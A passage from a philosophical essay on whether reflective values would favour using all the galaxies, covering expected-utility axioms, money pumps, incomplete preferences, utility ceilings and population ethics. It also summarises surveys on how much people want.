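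The urge to systematise also varies by subject. Hardly anyone wants a theory that unifies their tastes in food. Ngo thinks the urge is strongest in morality, but a commenter on his post replied that this may be true only of modern, educated Westerners, citing the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt asked people about acts that are offensive but harm nobody, such as a family eating its dog. Students at the University of Pennsylvania readily explained their judgements. Working-class adults he asked outside a McDonald's a few blocks away often responded with long pauses and disbelieving stares, as if the wrongness needed no explanation. These interviews are weak evidence of what people would think after a thousand years of reflection, but they give some reason to doubt that everyone starts out wanting a system.

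Another commenter asked why conflicting values are a problem. When loyalty and honesty pull Marta in different directions, she can go with whichever feels stronger at the time, as people do every day. Ngo answers that the old values are often too poorly defined to leave as they are. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway tram from several people towards one, but would not push a man in front of it to save the same number. The same people may agree that it makes no moral difference whether someone acts with a lever or with his hands. Those three judgements are inconsistent, and how strongly people feel about each one doesn't settle which to give up.

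Marta could deal with such conflicts by adding exceptions. One participant in the discussion compared moral skill to chess, where experts' rules gain detail and exceptions as they improve. Another asked why anyone who cares about three things would switch to caring about a fourth that happens to summarise them. If "reduce suffering" predicts Marta's reactions to the beaten dog and the battery hens, she can use it as a rule of thumb and go on caring about dogs and hens. Ngo replied that a good summary changes how people understand the things it covers, as Darwin's theory changed what biologists meant when they called an animal well fitted to its surroundings. But biologists had evidence that the new concept was better, while Marta would have only her preference for clear answers over familiar ones. Ngo concedes that his account is very speculative.

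Ngo (2021), in *Scope-sensitive ethics*, also defends a view that is far from a complete ethical system. It keeps the utilitarian idea that it is better to create more happiness and relieve more suffering, but doesn't measure everything on a single scale. If Marta thought this way, she could strongly prefer a million happy lives to a hundred without having any view on how much wilderness a given amount of music is worth.

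### What a consistent ranking requires

Decision theorists have an exact definition of a consistent ranking, which they take from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It covers lotteries as well as certain outcomes, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The person's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
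- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

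Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

Suppose Marta is choosing between a happy future confined to Earth and a gamble that ends in either a flourishing galaxy or extinction. Give extinction a utility of 0 and the galaxy a utility of 1. If she would be indifferent between the happy Earth and a gamble with a 90% chance of the galaxy and a 10% chance of extinction, the happy Earth has a utility of 0.9. A gamble with an even chance of each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so she should turn it down. If she were more willing to risk extinction, and the happy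 Earth had a utility of only 0.4, she should accept. Both sets of preferences are consistent. The utilities only describe what she would choose, so she can maximise expected utility without calculating it or wanting utility itself.

If Marta would refuse the gamble however small the chance of extinction, she violates continuity. Gustafsson (2022) gives a more everyday example in *Money-Pump Arguments*, in which someone prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any risk of sudden death to get the second. Many people would find that attitude sensible, so the axioms need some defence. The theorem doesn't provide one because, as Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems*, it describes what follows if someone obeys the axioms, not what happens to people who don't.

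### Paying to go round in a circle

The usual defence of the axioms is that people who break them can end up paying for nothing. Suppose Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She starts with a ticket to New York and 100 units of money, and each swap costs 1 unit. If she swaps for Los Angeles, then San Francisco, then New York, preferring each new ticket to the last, she ends up with her original ticket and 97 units.

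| Swap | Ticket she now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | New York | 100 |
| New York for Los Angeles | Los Angeles | 99 |
| Los Angeles for San Francisco | San Francisco | 98 |
| San Francisco for New York | New York | 97 |

Philosophers call an arrangement like this a money pump. The circular preferences it exploits can arise from sensible habits of comparison. Gustafsson describes an academic in 1955 who would give up a little pay for a grander title. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000. But the $1,000 gap between the top and bottom salaries matters to him, so he also prefers the assistant post to the full one. If a dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, three changes return him to his first offer $60 poorer.

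Francene can escape this version by looking ahead. If she knows all the offers in advance, she knows that she would accept the last one, so accepting the second swap would leave her with New York after paying more. She prefers to stay with Los Angeles, so she makes the first swap and refuses the second, and she has paid for a change she wanted.

Gustafsson describes a different money pump, which works on people who look ahead. A stranger offers to leave Francene alone for 1 unit. If she refuses, he will offer her San Francisco in exchange for New York, and if she refuses that, he will offer her Los Angeles. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take Los Angeles because she prefers it to New York. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and she would take San Francisco. So at the first she is choosing between San Francisco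 and New York less 1 unit, and she pays if her preference for New York over San Francisco is worth more than 1 unit to her. She could have kept her ticket for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she knows she wouldn't have refused the later ones. By extending the series, the stranger could get more than a million dollars from her.

Few people ever meet such a stranger. Gustafsson thinks this doesn't matter, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. If Marta reflected and found that her preferences were circular, she would have a good reason to change them, though she would still have to decide which preference to give up.

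### Living with gaps

A ranking can be incomplete without being cyclic. Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal pots of money would make her prefer that pot. But she still has no preference when the dollar is added, so she has a preferential gap. Marta may have one between a galaxy of music and a galaxy of minds unlike any she has met.

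A comparison that Marta has never made isn't necessarily a gap in her preferences. In Gustafsson's sense, she already has a preference between two galaxies if she would rank them on comparing them, much as a calculator can work out sums it doesn't store. Reflection would reveal many preferences of this kind, and the question is whether it would leave any gaps.

Gaps in a person's preferences need not lose her money the way circles can. Without a rule to prevent it, the owner of the egg could swap it for the album and then pay a dollar to swap back. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they lose her a dollar. Thornley's simple remedy is never to choose anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Getting the egg back for a dollar is worse than having kept it, so she keeps the album.

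This policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she plans ahead. Suppose she turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the policy rules out B. This would make her act against a preference only if C were worse than B. But then both would be worse than A, and since she planned ahead, she would have taken A.

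Another way to avoid the loss is to be cautious and refuse the first swap, because it can't bring the owner anything she prefers to the egg and might lead to her losing a dollar. Gustafsson designed a longer series of offers to catch people who are cautious in this way. A dealer visits the owner of the egg and makes these offers in order, moving on to the next each time she refuses:

1. She pays $1 and he goes away.
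2. She pays $2 and he goes away.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg and her money. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, because she has no preference between the egg and the album less $1. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album less $1, when she could have had the album for free, and it can't get her anything she prefers to the album. So she would accept the third offer as a precaution. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the egg less $2, and it can't get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1, so she accepts the first offer and pays the dollar.

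Someone who follows Thornley's policy can refuse all four offers. Having turned down the album at the third, she won't pay for it at the fourth, so she has nothing to take precautions against. Gustafsson had already considered a similar policy: sticking to one's plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He agrees that this policy would block his argument if rationality required it, but he doesn't see why rationality would. Her only reason for ruling out paying a dollar for the album was that she could have it for free. By the fourth offer she no longer can, and what she refused earlier is a sunk cost.

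Even if Gustafsson is right that Marta could rationally take the fourth offer, she could also rationally refuse it. If she can rely on herself to refuse, she loses nothing by having gaps in her ranking. Gustafsson condemns preferences that allow a person to harm herself, but on reflection Marta might care more about whether she actually would. If she wouldn't, the dealer gives her no reason to complete her ranking. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to her either. Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences doesn't assume completeness, so it still applies.

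Thornley's policy might gradually fill in the gaps in her preferences, since each refusal limits what she can choose later. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, considers this worry for artificial agents that follow a closely related rule. He compares them to a mule that can't decide between hay and water. Once it sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay. Petersen proves that if the agent keeps meeting options it had never thought of, its past choices may settle some comparisons but will always leave others open.

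Another argument against gaps doesn't involve exploitation. Suppose Marta scores galaxies separately for music and for wilderness, and prefers one option to another only if it does better on both. She can have a galaxy that scores 1 for each, or toss a coin. Heads gives her a galaxy that scores 3 for music and 0 for wilderness, and tails gives her the reverse. The coin gives her an average of 1.5 for each, so she prefers to toss it. But whichever way it lands, she gets a galaxy that she doesn't prefer to the one she gave up.

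That conflicts with an attractive principle called Negative Dominance, on which you should prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer at least one of its possible outcomes to at least one of the other's. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, given a wide enough range of options, nobody can have gaps, obey the independence axiom and respect Negative Dominance all at once. A follow-up, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), makes a case against gaps on this basis, but it also gives reasons to keep them. One is that rules for comparing gambles seem an odd basis for deciding how two certain outcomes compare. Another is that, under fairly weak assumptions, any ranking of infinite outcomes must either contain gaps or be impossible to describe in finite terms. This could affect Marta if she cares about a future that never ends.

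Incomplete preferences may be enough for the larger argument. If Marta thinks using a galaxy is better for music, happiness and friendship than leaving it empty, she can prefer using it without knowing how to weigh the three against each other. But suppose she also values wilderness, and thinks an empty galaxy is better for that. If she can't say how much wilderness is worth compared with the others, she may have no preference between filling the galaxies and leaving them alone.

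### What a consistent person can care about

Even if Marta ends up with a complete and consistent ranking, the axioms don't determine what she ranks, and she could rank things other than arrangements of matter. Gustafsson considers someone who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to going mountaineering. But when the only choices are staying at home and going mountaineering, he prefers mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences aren't circular, because staying at home as a coward and staying at home for other reasons are different outcomes for him.

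In the same way, Marta can care about her acts, her promises and her character. If she has promised never to touch a certain galaxy, she might give a utility of 1 to leaving it empty and keeping her word, and 0.2 to filling it with happy choirs and breaking her word. These numbers satisfy every axiom, and if she maximises expected utility she will leave the galaxy alone. The axioms also don't require her utility to keep rising with the number of galaxies.

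This freedom also makes it harder to show that anyone is inconsistent. Francene could claim that she enjoys changing her plans, and that 3 units was a fair price for three changes. If she may describe outcomes as finely as she likes, she can explain away any loss. To prevent this, Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one of them. He allows people to care about cowardice, but not to care, for its own sake, about sticking to a plan or having been money-pumped.

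He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory. To use a money pump against someone, one must first decide which concerns are reasonable, and one can't decide that from consistency alone. Many people seem to think it reasonable to care about sticking to their plans, and someone with that concern can turn down the dealer's fourth offer because of it.

### What people do when they see that they have broken an axiom

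Experiments offer some evidence about whether ordinary people find the axioms compelling. Some early researchers guided people through reconciling their inconsistent choices, which makes it hard to tell whether people changed their minds or wanted to please the experimenter. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people explicit arguments for the axioms, and violations persisted. For a long time, researchers usually thought such choices mostly reflected what people really wanted.

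In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people in a laboratory which of several axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with an incentive to answer sincerely. The same people then chose between lotteries, and some of their choices could violate the axioms they had picked. When that happened, they could change their choices, withdraw their support for the axiom, or leave things as they were.

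Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit. An earlier working paper by Nielsen and Rehbeck (2019) made the stronger claim that a majority did so, and concluded that most of the violations were mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment, in which mistakes correlated with response time and with measures of cognitive ability.

These results favour premise 2 more than Slovic and Tversky's do, because people were correcting themselves by a rule they had endorsed. But they had only just met that rule in abstract terms. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that experiments in this field involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". It contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, which starts with the abstract rule, with one that Humphrey and Kruse favour, which confronts people directly. Support may also differ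 from axiom to axiom, which Varaine and colleagues have examined by repeating Nielsen and Rehbeck's study.

A choice between two lotteries can't show whether someone's ranking is complete, because a person who has to pick either the egg or the album will pick one even if she is indifferent or can't rank the two. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment on decisions under uncertainty that found both gaps in people's rankings and preferences that run in a circle. People may therefore start out further from a consistent ranking than most theories allow, since theorists usually relax either completeness or transitivity and keep the other. Even if someone corrects a mistake in a choice between small gambles, that doesn't show she would settle every comparison between possible universes.

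### The maximiser pill

Suppose someone offers Marta a pill that would turn her into an expected-utility maximiser. She should first ask what she would then be maximising, because her preferences could satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory even if she wanted nothing but bricks. If she refuses because she doesn't know what she would come to want, her refusal shows only that she cares more about the content of her values than about their form.

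A pill that only made existing preferences consistent would be harder to refuse, but it too has a drawback. Francene's pill would have to break her circle of preferences somewhere. If it removed her preference for Los Angeles over New York, she would later pay to exchange a ticket to Los Angeles for one to New York. By her current preferences, she would be paying for a worse holiday. The same objection applies to breaking either of the other two links. She might still take the pill if she expected to meet many strangers with tickets, or refuse it if she expected to meet none.

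Marta's preferences have gaps rather than a circle, so she has less to gain from the pill. Thornley's policy already protects her from the dealer, and the pill would settle questions on which she has no view. It might also erase distinctions she makes between circumstances, such as being strict with her children at home and indulgent with strangers' children on the bus. A carefully made pill could preserve these distinctions by writing the circumstances into her ranking, but it would change her less the more carefully it preserved what she cares about.

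Marta's refusal of the pill isn't strong evidence against premise 2, because she refuses it before she has reflected. People may also be wary of sudden changes that they would accept gradually. Harriet, who wishes she didn't want her colleague to suffer, would presumably welcome a pill that removed her malice, and she would then have one less conflict. Marta could likewise become more consistent by resolving the conflicts that trouble her one at a time, without ever wanting consistency for its own sake. But once the remaining conflicts and gaps no longer bothered her, she would have little reason to go on, and her ranking might still be far from complete.

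## Whether reflected values call for the whole universe

Suppose that Marta's ranking, despite its gaps, is settled enough for her to compare a galaxy in use with a galaxy left alone. Premise 3 is that she will favour using ever more of them. This could be true even though nearly everything she cares about is small, such as two children, a choir and some forests. Those concerns take few resources to satisfy, so almost the whole universe would still be available, and she could use it for even a faint concern.

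### The concern that fills up last

Some made-up numbers show how strongly vast resources favour a value that keeps rising over one that flattens out. Let "local goods" cover everything Marta wants for her family, her city and a flourishing Earth, and let x galaxies spent on them be worth

100 × ln(1 + x),

where ln is the natural logarithm, which keeps rising but ever more slowly. Let a cosmic project, such as filling distant galaxies with happy strangers, be worth 0.001 per galaxy. At the start, a given amount of resources is worth 100,000 times as much to Marta if she spends it on local goods. Anyone watching her would conclude that she didn't care about the project at all.

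The value of a further galaxy to local goods is 100/(1 + x), which falls as x grows and reaches 0.001 when x = 99,999. The first 99,999 galaxies therefore go to local goods, and all the rest go to the project.

| Galaxies available | To local goods | To the project | Project's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 200,000 | 99,999 | 100,001 | 50% |
| 1 million | 99,999 | 900,001 | 90% |
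| 20 billion | 99,999 | 19,999,900,001 | 99.9995% |

Marta gives up very little by giving the project nearly all the galaxies. If she spent all 20 billion on local goods instead, the value of those goods would rise from about 1,150 to about 2,370, but she would lose a project worth 20 million. The exact weights hardly affect the split. If she cared a thousand times less about the project, it would still get 99.5% of the galaxies.

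Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts a general version of this argument. If people decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. The essay doubts that these preferences will be altruistic, but this matters less for premise 3 than for whether the future is good, because premise 3 doesn't require a good result.

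### A project that can be nearly finished

Marta may have no linear concerns. Suppose the project is satiable instead, and y galaxies spent on it are worth

1 − e^(−y/10),

where e is about 2.718. Ten galaxies achieve 63% of everything the project could ever achieve, and a hundred achieve 99.995%. Suppose also that she has already provided for her local goods and they need nothing more. The next galaxy adds very little to the project, but it does add something, and so does the last of the 20 billion. Its contribution is a decimal point followed by about 870 million zeros before the first other digit. If Marta has no reason at all to leave that galaxy alone, she prefers to use it.

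A preference that faint gives way to almost anything on the other side. Say she puts a value of 10^−12 on each untouched galaxy, so that all 20 billion together are worth 0.02, or 2% of the project. The value of a further galaxy to the project is (1/10) × e^(−y/10), which falls to 10^−12 when

y = 10 × ln(10^11) ≈ 253.

She uses about 253 of the 20 billion galaxies, or one in 80 million, and leaves the rest alone. This is far from a drastic reconfiguration. The same regard for untouched galaxies would not have changed the linear project, which was worth a billion times as much per galaxy.

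Effort, or a small risk that distant settlements would go wrong, could also stop her. So whether she wants the whole universe depends on how her concerns level off. If a concern is truly linear, she will make a real sacrifice for every galaxy. If it is satiable, she will take the galaxies only if she sacrifices nothing for them, and premise 3 then relies almost entirely on premise 4, the claim that nothing else she values would stop her.

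A concern can also lie between these two. The logarithm in the first example rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. If the value Marta places on local goods really followed it, that value would outweigh her regard for untouched galaxies even when only one was left. Her wishes for her children probably don't work like that, but her wish that there should be music might, if there is always more music worth writing.

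### Whether the present arrangement could be the best one

Another argument for premise 3 doesn't assume a particular utility function. The matter in 20 billion galaxies could be arranged in an astronomical number of ways, and gravity and nuclear physics produced the present arrangement independently of Marta's values. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this arrangement were the best by her values, whatever they are. Forethought similarly argues that a society is unlikely to reach a near-best future if nobody aims at it.

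But the coincidence argument shows only that some other arrangement is probably better. That arrangement might differ from the present one in 253 galaxies, or in a single solar system. If Marta doesn't care what happens in places where nobody lives, a vast number of arrangements tie for best, and many of them leave the distant galaxies as they are.

It is not always a coincidence when something untouched ranks highest. Someone who loves an ancient forest may value the fact that nobody placed the trees, without thinking that their positions are ideal. Similarly, a ranking that takes account of how things came about can favour a galaxy because it is untouched. The case for preservation relies partly on such rankings.

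### What different values would do with another galaxy

Total hedonism, which adds up all the pleasure in the world and subtracts the pain, is the clearest example of a linear value. In the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill calculate that, on this view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

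Linear values are also "separable", meaning that each region of space contributes to the total independently of the others. So some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best universe repeats that arrangement everywhere. It might be as big as a planet or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running one brief experience of bliss. Moorhouse and MacAskill think almost every other use of the same matter would fall far short, because the best experiences seem to be so much better than the rest. They mention a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds nobody has built, but it affects only how particular a hedonist must be about what to do with the galaxies, not whether she wants them.

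Even a total hedonist might lose interest in gaining more galaxies if she hoped to produce an infinite amount of value. In the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill (2025) argues that she would try the most promising methods first, so each additional galaxy would raise her chance of success by less. He adds that she would still want the future to go in a very specific and unusual way.

Other theories of population give different answers. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, but adding lives above that threshold is always better, however many there already are. Variable-value views combine total wellbeing with the average. If extra people come to matter less and less on such a view, someone who holds it would soon stop wanting more galaxies to add people, and would want them only if they could make existing lives better.

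Marta might be content with the common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill use "easygoing liberalism" to mean the view that a rich, free and happy society like this is at least half as good as the best future. They doubt that the view survives scrutiny. The amount people would give to a charity often barely depends on how many it would help, and if that is irrational, being content with one small utopia may be irrational too. They also compare a great future to a mirage that recedes as we approach it. People get used to improvements and then notice how much better things could still be, so those living in this utopia might come to find it mediocre.

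Neither point settles what Marta should think. If she got used to paradise and wanted more, that might reflect her appetite rather than a discovery about what is valuable. She could also be dissatisfied with one planet's culture without wanting a second planet.

The essay also suggests that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, so that one serious failure ruins the whole. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only 0.5^5, or about 0.03. This is a good reason to think an excellent future is hard to reach, but it is a reason to want more galaxies only if scale is one of the factors. If Marta judged a future by multiplying its happiness, freedom and variety, she could keep improving a single solar system indefinitely.

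Person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody who will exist in either case. On these views, creating a happy person doesn't benefit her, because she would otherwise not have existed. The galaxies therefore have value only insofar as they can benefit people who will exist anyway. These views allow filling the universe with new people but give no reason to do so.

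How much a person could gain from more galaxies depends on what she wants for herself. One star could keep a very large population comfortable for billions of years, so most self-interested wishes could be met with far fewer stars than the universe contains. But Forethought points out that self-interest can coherently grow in proportion to resources. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of herself as possible. A person who hoped to outlive the stars could also use fuel from other galaxies.

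Collectors and rivals also want a great deal, though not always for use. A collector may want to own every galaxy and change none of them. Someone who wants to own more galaxy-sized works of art than her rival cares about the difference between their collections, so she is no further ahead if each owns ten billion than if each owns one. Two such rivals could fill the universe with art if neither trusted the other to stop, even though one piece each would have satisfied them equally well. Rivalry is therefore a reason to think drastic reconfiguration might happen, but a weaker reason to think people would prefer it.

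Impatience would weaken all these wishes. Suppose Marta discounts the future by 2% a year, so that a benefit a year from now counts for 98% as much as the same benefit today. A benefit a thousand years away then counts for less than two billionths of its full worth. The Andromeda galaxy would take at least 2.5 million years to reach, and the fraction by which she would count happiness there has about 22,000 zeros after the decimal point. Many philosophers think such discounting is a mistake, and Marta would drop it if she agreed with them on reflection. If she kept it, she would have almost no interest in anything beyond nearby stars.

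On suffering-focused views, reducing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. A lifeless galaxy contains no suffering, so filling it with people cannot reduce suffering there and may add some. MacAskill acknowledges that settling other star systems on a large scale might be a moral catastrophe from some suffering-focused and some environmentalist perspectives. For suffering-focused views, the answer depends on how much more weight suffering gets than happiness. MacAskill tentatively estimates that it deserves about four to ten times as much. At ten times, a settled galaxy would still be better than an empty one as long as less than one part in eleven of its resources produced suffering and the rest produced happiness of the same intensity. Only someone who gave suffering overwhelming weight would have reason to oppose settling a galaxy with so much more happiness than suffering.

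### Ceilings on value

Moorhouse and MacAskill sort these views into bounded ones, on which there is some amount of value that no universe could exceed, and unbounded ones, on which a large enough universe could always be better than any given one. They measure value by comparing gambles, with extinction set at 0 and the best feasible future at 1.

Whether a ceiling on value means that Marta will eventually have enough depends first on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, our part may be too small to bring the total noticeably closer to it. Suppose N flourishing galaxies are worth N/(N + 10^15), which can never exceed 1, and other civilisations beyond our reach have already created 10^15 of them. The universe is then worth 0.5 before we do anything. Adding our 20 billion raises this by about 0.000005, and the last galaxy we add is worth 99.998% as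 much as the first. Forethought concludes that views of this kind are linear in practice.

But in this example each of our galaxies adds only about 2.5 × 10^−16, far less than the 10^−12 Marta put on leaving a galaxy untouched. If the number of flourishing galaxies elsewhere reduces the weight of one of her concerns, her other concerns may outweigh it. She would have to ask whether the untouched galaxies elsewhere should reduce the weight she gives to wilderness in the same way.

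The alternative is to cap the value of the difference humanity makes, ignoring whatever exists elsewhere. With a low enough cap, a common-sense utopia could be nearly as good as any future could be. But this leads to odd choices. Suppose distant aliens have given their part of the universe a value of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. One plan adds 5 in either case, so the total will be 5 or 15. Another adds 16 if the aliens' part is worth 0 and destroys 4 if it is worth 10, so the total will be 16 or 6. The second plan is plainly better for the universe, because it offers even chances of 6 and 16 rather than 5 and 15. But a person who counts only the difference she makes, and gives no credit above 10, scores the first plan at 5 and the second at (10 − 4)/2 = 3, so she chooses the first.

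Someone who accepts this must also decide how to combine good and bad things. She could subtract the bad from the good and then apply the ceiling to the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a tiny change could then make a large difference to the future's value. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled a larger number of happy galaxies, adding a utopia around one star would turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

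Or she could limit goods and bads separately and add the two. The reachable universe has about 10^22 stars. If a utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the limit on goods, and bads are treated the same way, then one star's worth of misery gets at least halfway to the limit on bads. A civilisation with that much misery would therefore score less than 0.5, even if it used all the other stars perfectly. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views like this "fussy", because so few futures satisfy them, and they conclude that most plausible views are fussy in some way.

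A fussy view need not call for settling the whole universe. Someone who has nearly reached the limit on goods gains almost nothing from another galaxy, and each galaxy she settles brings some risk of misery. If the expected misery in each galaxy were as bad as one millionth of the satiable project is good, she would stop at about 115 galaxies. So *No Easy Eutopia* strongly supports premise 3 only for views that are linear within our reach. For a view that sets a low limit on goods and gives great weight to suffering, the paper's reasoning favours a small and careful civilisation.

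Marta may not know which of these views is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides her confidence equally among three of them: one with no limits, one with limits on both good and bad, and one with a limit only on good. The common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the first and 0.8 on each of the others. Its average score is about 0.53, so the rest of the universe seems to be worth less than what one star has already provided.

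The plain average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was vastly larger than anyone had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the influence of the unlimited view to less than a billionth, because so much more could now be gained on that view. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that absurd. On the methods they consider more plausible, more is at stake on the unlimited view than on the others, and it tends to dominate choices between good futures. They don't press this conclusion, because there is no agreed way to compare stakes between moral views. The conclusion also repeats the marginal argument within Marta's own uncertainty, since a linear view that she only half believes may end up determining how most of the galaxies are used.

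### Gambles that force a ceiling

The theory of consistent choice gives Marta a reason to put some upper limit on her utility function. The usual theorem covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes, where an unbounded utility function causes no contradiction. But it does cause one if she wants her ranking to obey the same axioms for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes.

Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on the first toss, Marta gets an outcome with a utility of 2. If it happens on the second she gets 4, on the third 8, and so on. The expected utility is

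(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. This is a version of the St Petersburg paradox, which mathematicians have discussed since the eighteenth century. Whatever Marta wins will have a finite utility, so she will always wish she could hand it back and play again.

The game also breaks the continuity axiom. Marta prefers the game to a happy Earth, and a happy Earth to extinction. Continuity requires that some mixture of the game and extinction be worse than the happy Earth. But even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing has infinite expected utility, so every such mixture is better. Any unbounded utility function allows a game like this, because there is always an outcome good enough for the next prize. Keeping the axioms for every gamble therefore requires a utility function with an upper limit. A similar game with ever-worse outcomes shows that it needs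 a lower limit too.

Marta could reply that nobody will offer her an endless game. If the prizes were galaxies, the bank would run out after 34 tosses, because 2^34 is about 17 billion, and the game would be worth only about 35 galaxies. Consistency requires her utility to have a ceiling, but because the supply of galaxies is finite, the ceiling can be too high to affect what she wants. If y galaxies were worth 1 − e^(−y/10^12), her utility would have a limit, but the last of the 20 billion would still be worth 98% as much as the first.

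Intuitions about more ordinary gambles lower it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If value is linear in resources and the utopia uses one star in 10^22, the gamble is about 10^17 times as good. Most people would find that conclusion crazy. If Marta ranked the certain utopia above even a 50% chance of the best feasible future, everything beyond the first star would be worth less to her than the first star.

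She might also refuse such a gamble because she thinks it wrong to risk other people's lives, in which case her refusal wouldn't show how she ranks the outcomes. Even a firm refusal is consistent with the weak form of premise 3. A person can think that a single happy planet is 99% as good as a happy universe, turn down any appreciable risk to the planet, and still take the rest of the universe if she can have it without risking or giving up anything.

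### Holding a galaxy without using it

Someone could want control over every galaxy without wanting anything done with most of them. In the example with 253 galaxies, Marta would have a reason to protect the others from people who meant to use them. She might also want to hold galaxies she had no use for so that she could trade them.

MacAskill notes that whoever reaches a star system first may keep it, because star systems could be easier to defend than to attack. Whoever sends the first wave of the fastest self-copying probes might then permanently control nearly all the resources anyone will ever reach. Even a person with modest wishes could have good reason to want to send that wave, or to want a treaty against sending one.

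So a desire to expand is poor evidence for premise 3. But the distinction between holding a galaxy and using it is less clear if guarding the galaxy means interfering with life already there. A protector who found animals or alien people suffering might want to change a lot.

### What people say they want

Forethought describes people today as having "a bunch of things they like, including their own power" and wanting more of them. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), the psychologists Hornsey, Bain and colleagues studied whether there is a point at which people would have enough. They asked 2,392 people in nine regions, including Australia, China, Peru and Russia, and then a larger sample in 27 countries, to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. On average, participants chose between 70 and 80. In the first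 study, over a third wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted to be happy all the time.

Most people gave finite answers to the questions about intelligence and lifespan, although neither question had an upper limit. The average ideal IQ in the first study was about 123, after the researchers capped a few extreme answers at 228. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. When participants imagined a pill that would keep them young for ever, the median rose only to 120 years, and 29% wanted to live for ever. People in countries with strong Buddhist, Confucian, Hindu or similar traditions gave more moderate answers. Their median ideal lifespan with the pill was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere.

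In the same studies, participants also rated the ideal levels of nine features of their own society, including morality, equality of opportunity, creativity, technological progress and freedom from crime. Again the averages fell well short of 100, and in the second study they ranged from 61 in South Korea to 82 in the Philippines. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that people may have found it harder to picture a perfect society than a perfect life.

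Money is a closer match for premise 3, because a person can always have more of it. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their absolutely ideal life. The options ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough to make them the richest person in the world. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Between 8% and 39%, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. These people tended to be younger city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence.

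Some economists were unconvinced by the study. According to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an account of it published by CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity, they pointed to an American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. Economists had taken it to show that as people grow richer, new wants replace the ones they have satisfied. Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, answer that this conclusion came from highly selective parts of the data. The objection is fair in principle, because someone who names $10 million today might name more once she had it. But Marta would have to decide on reflection whether to welcome her new wants. Bain also thinks that treating unlimited wants as human nature puts social pressure on people to buy more than they really want. If so, clearer thinking might lower their demands.

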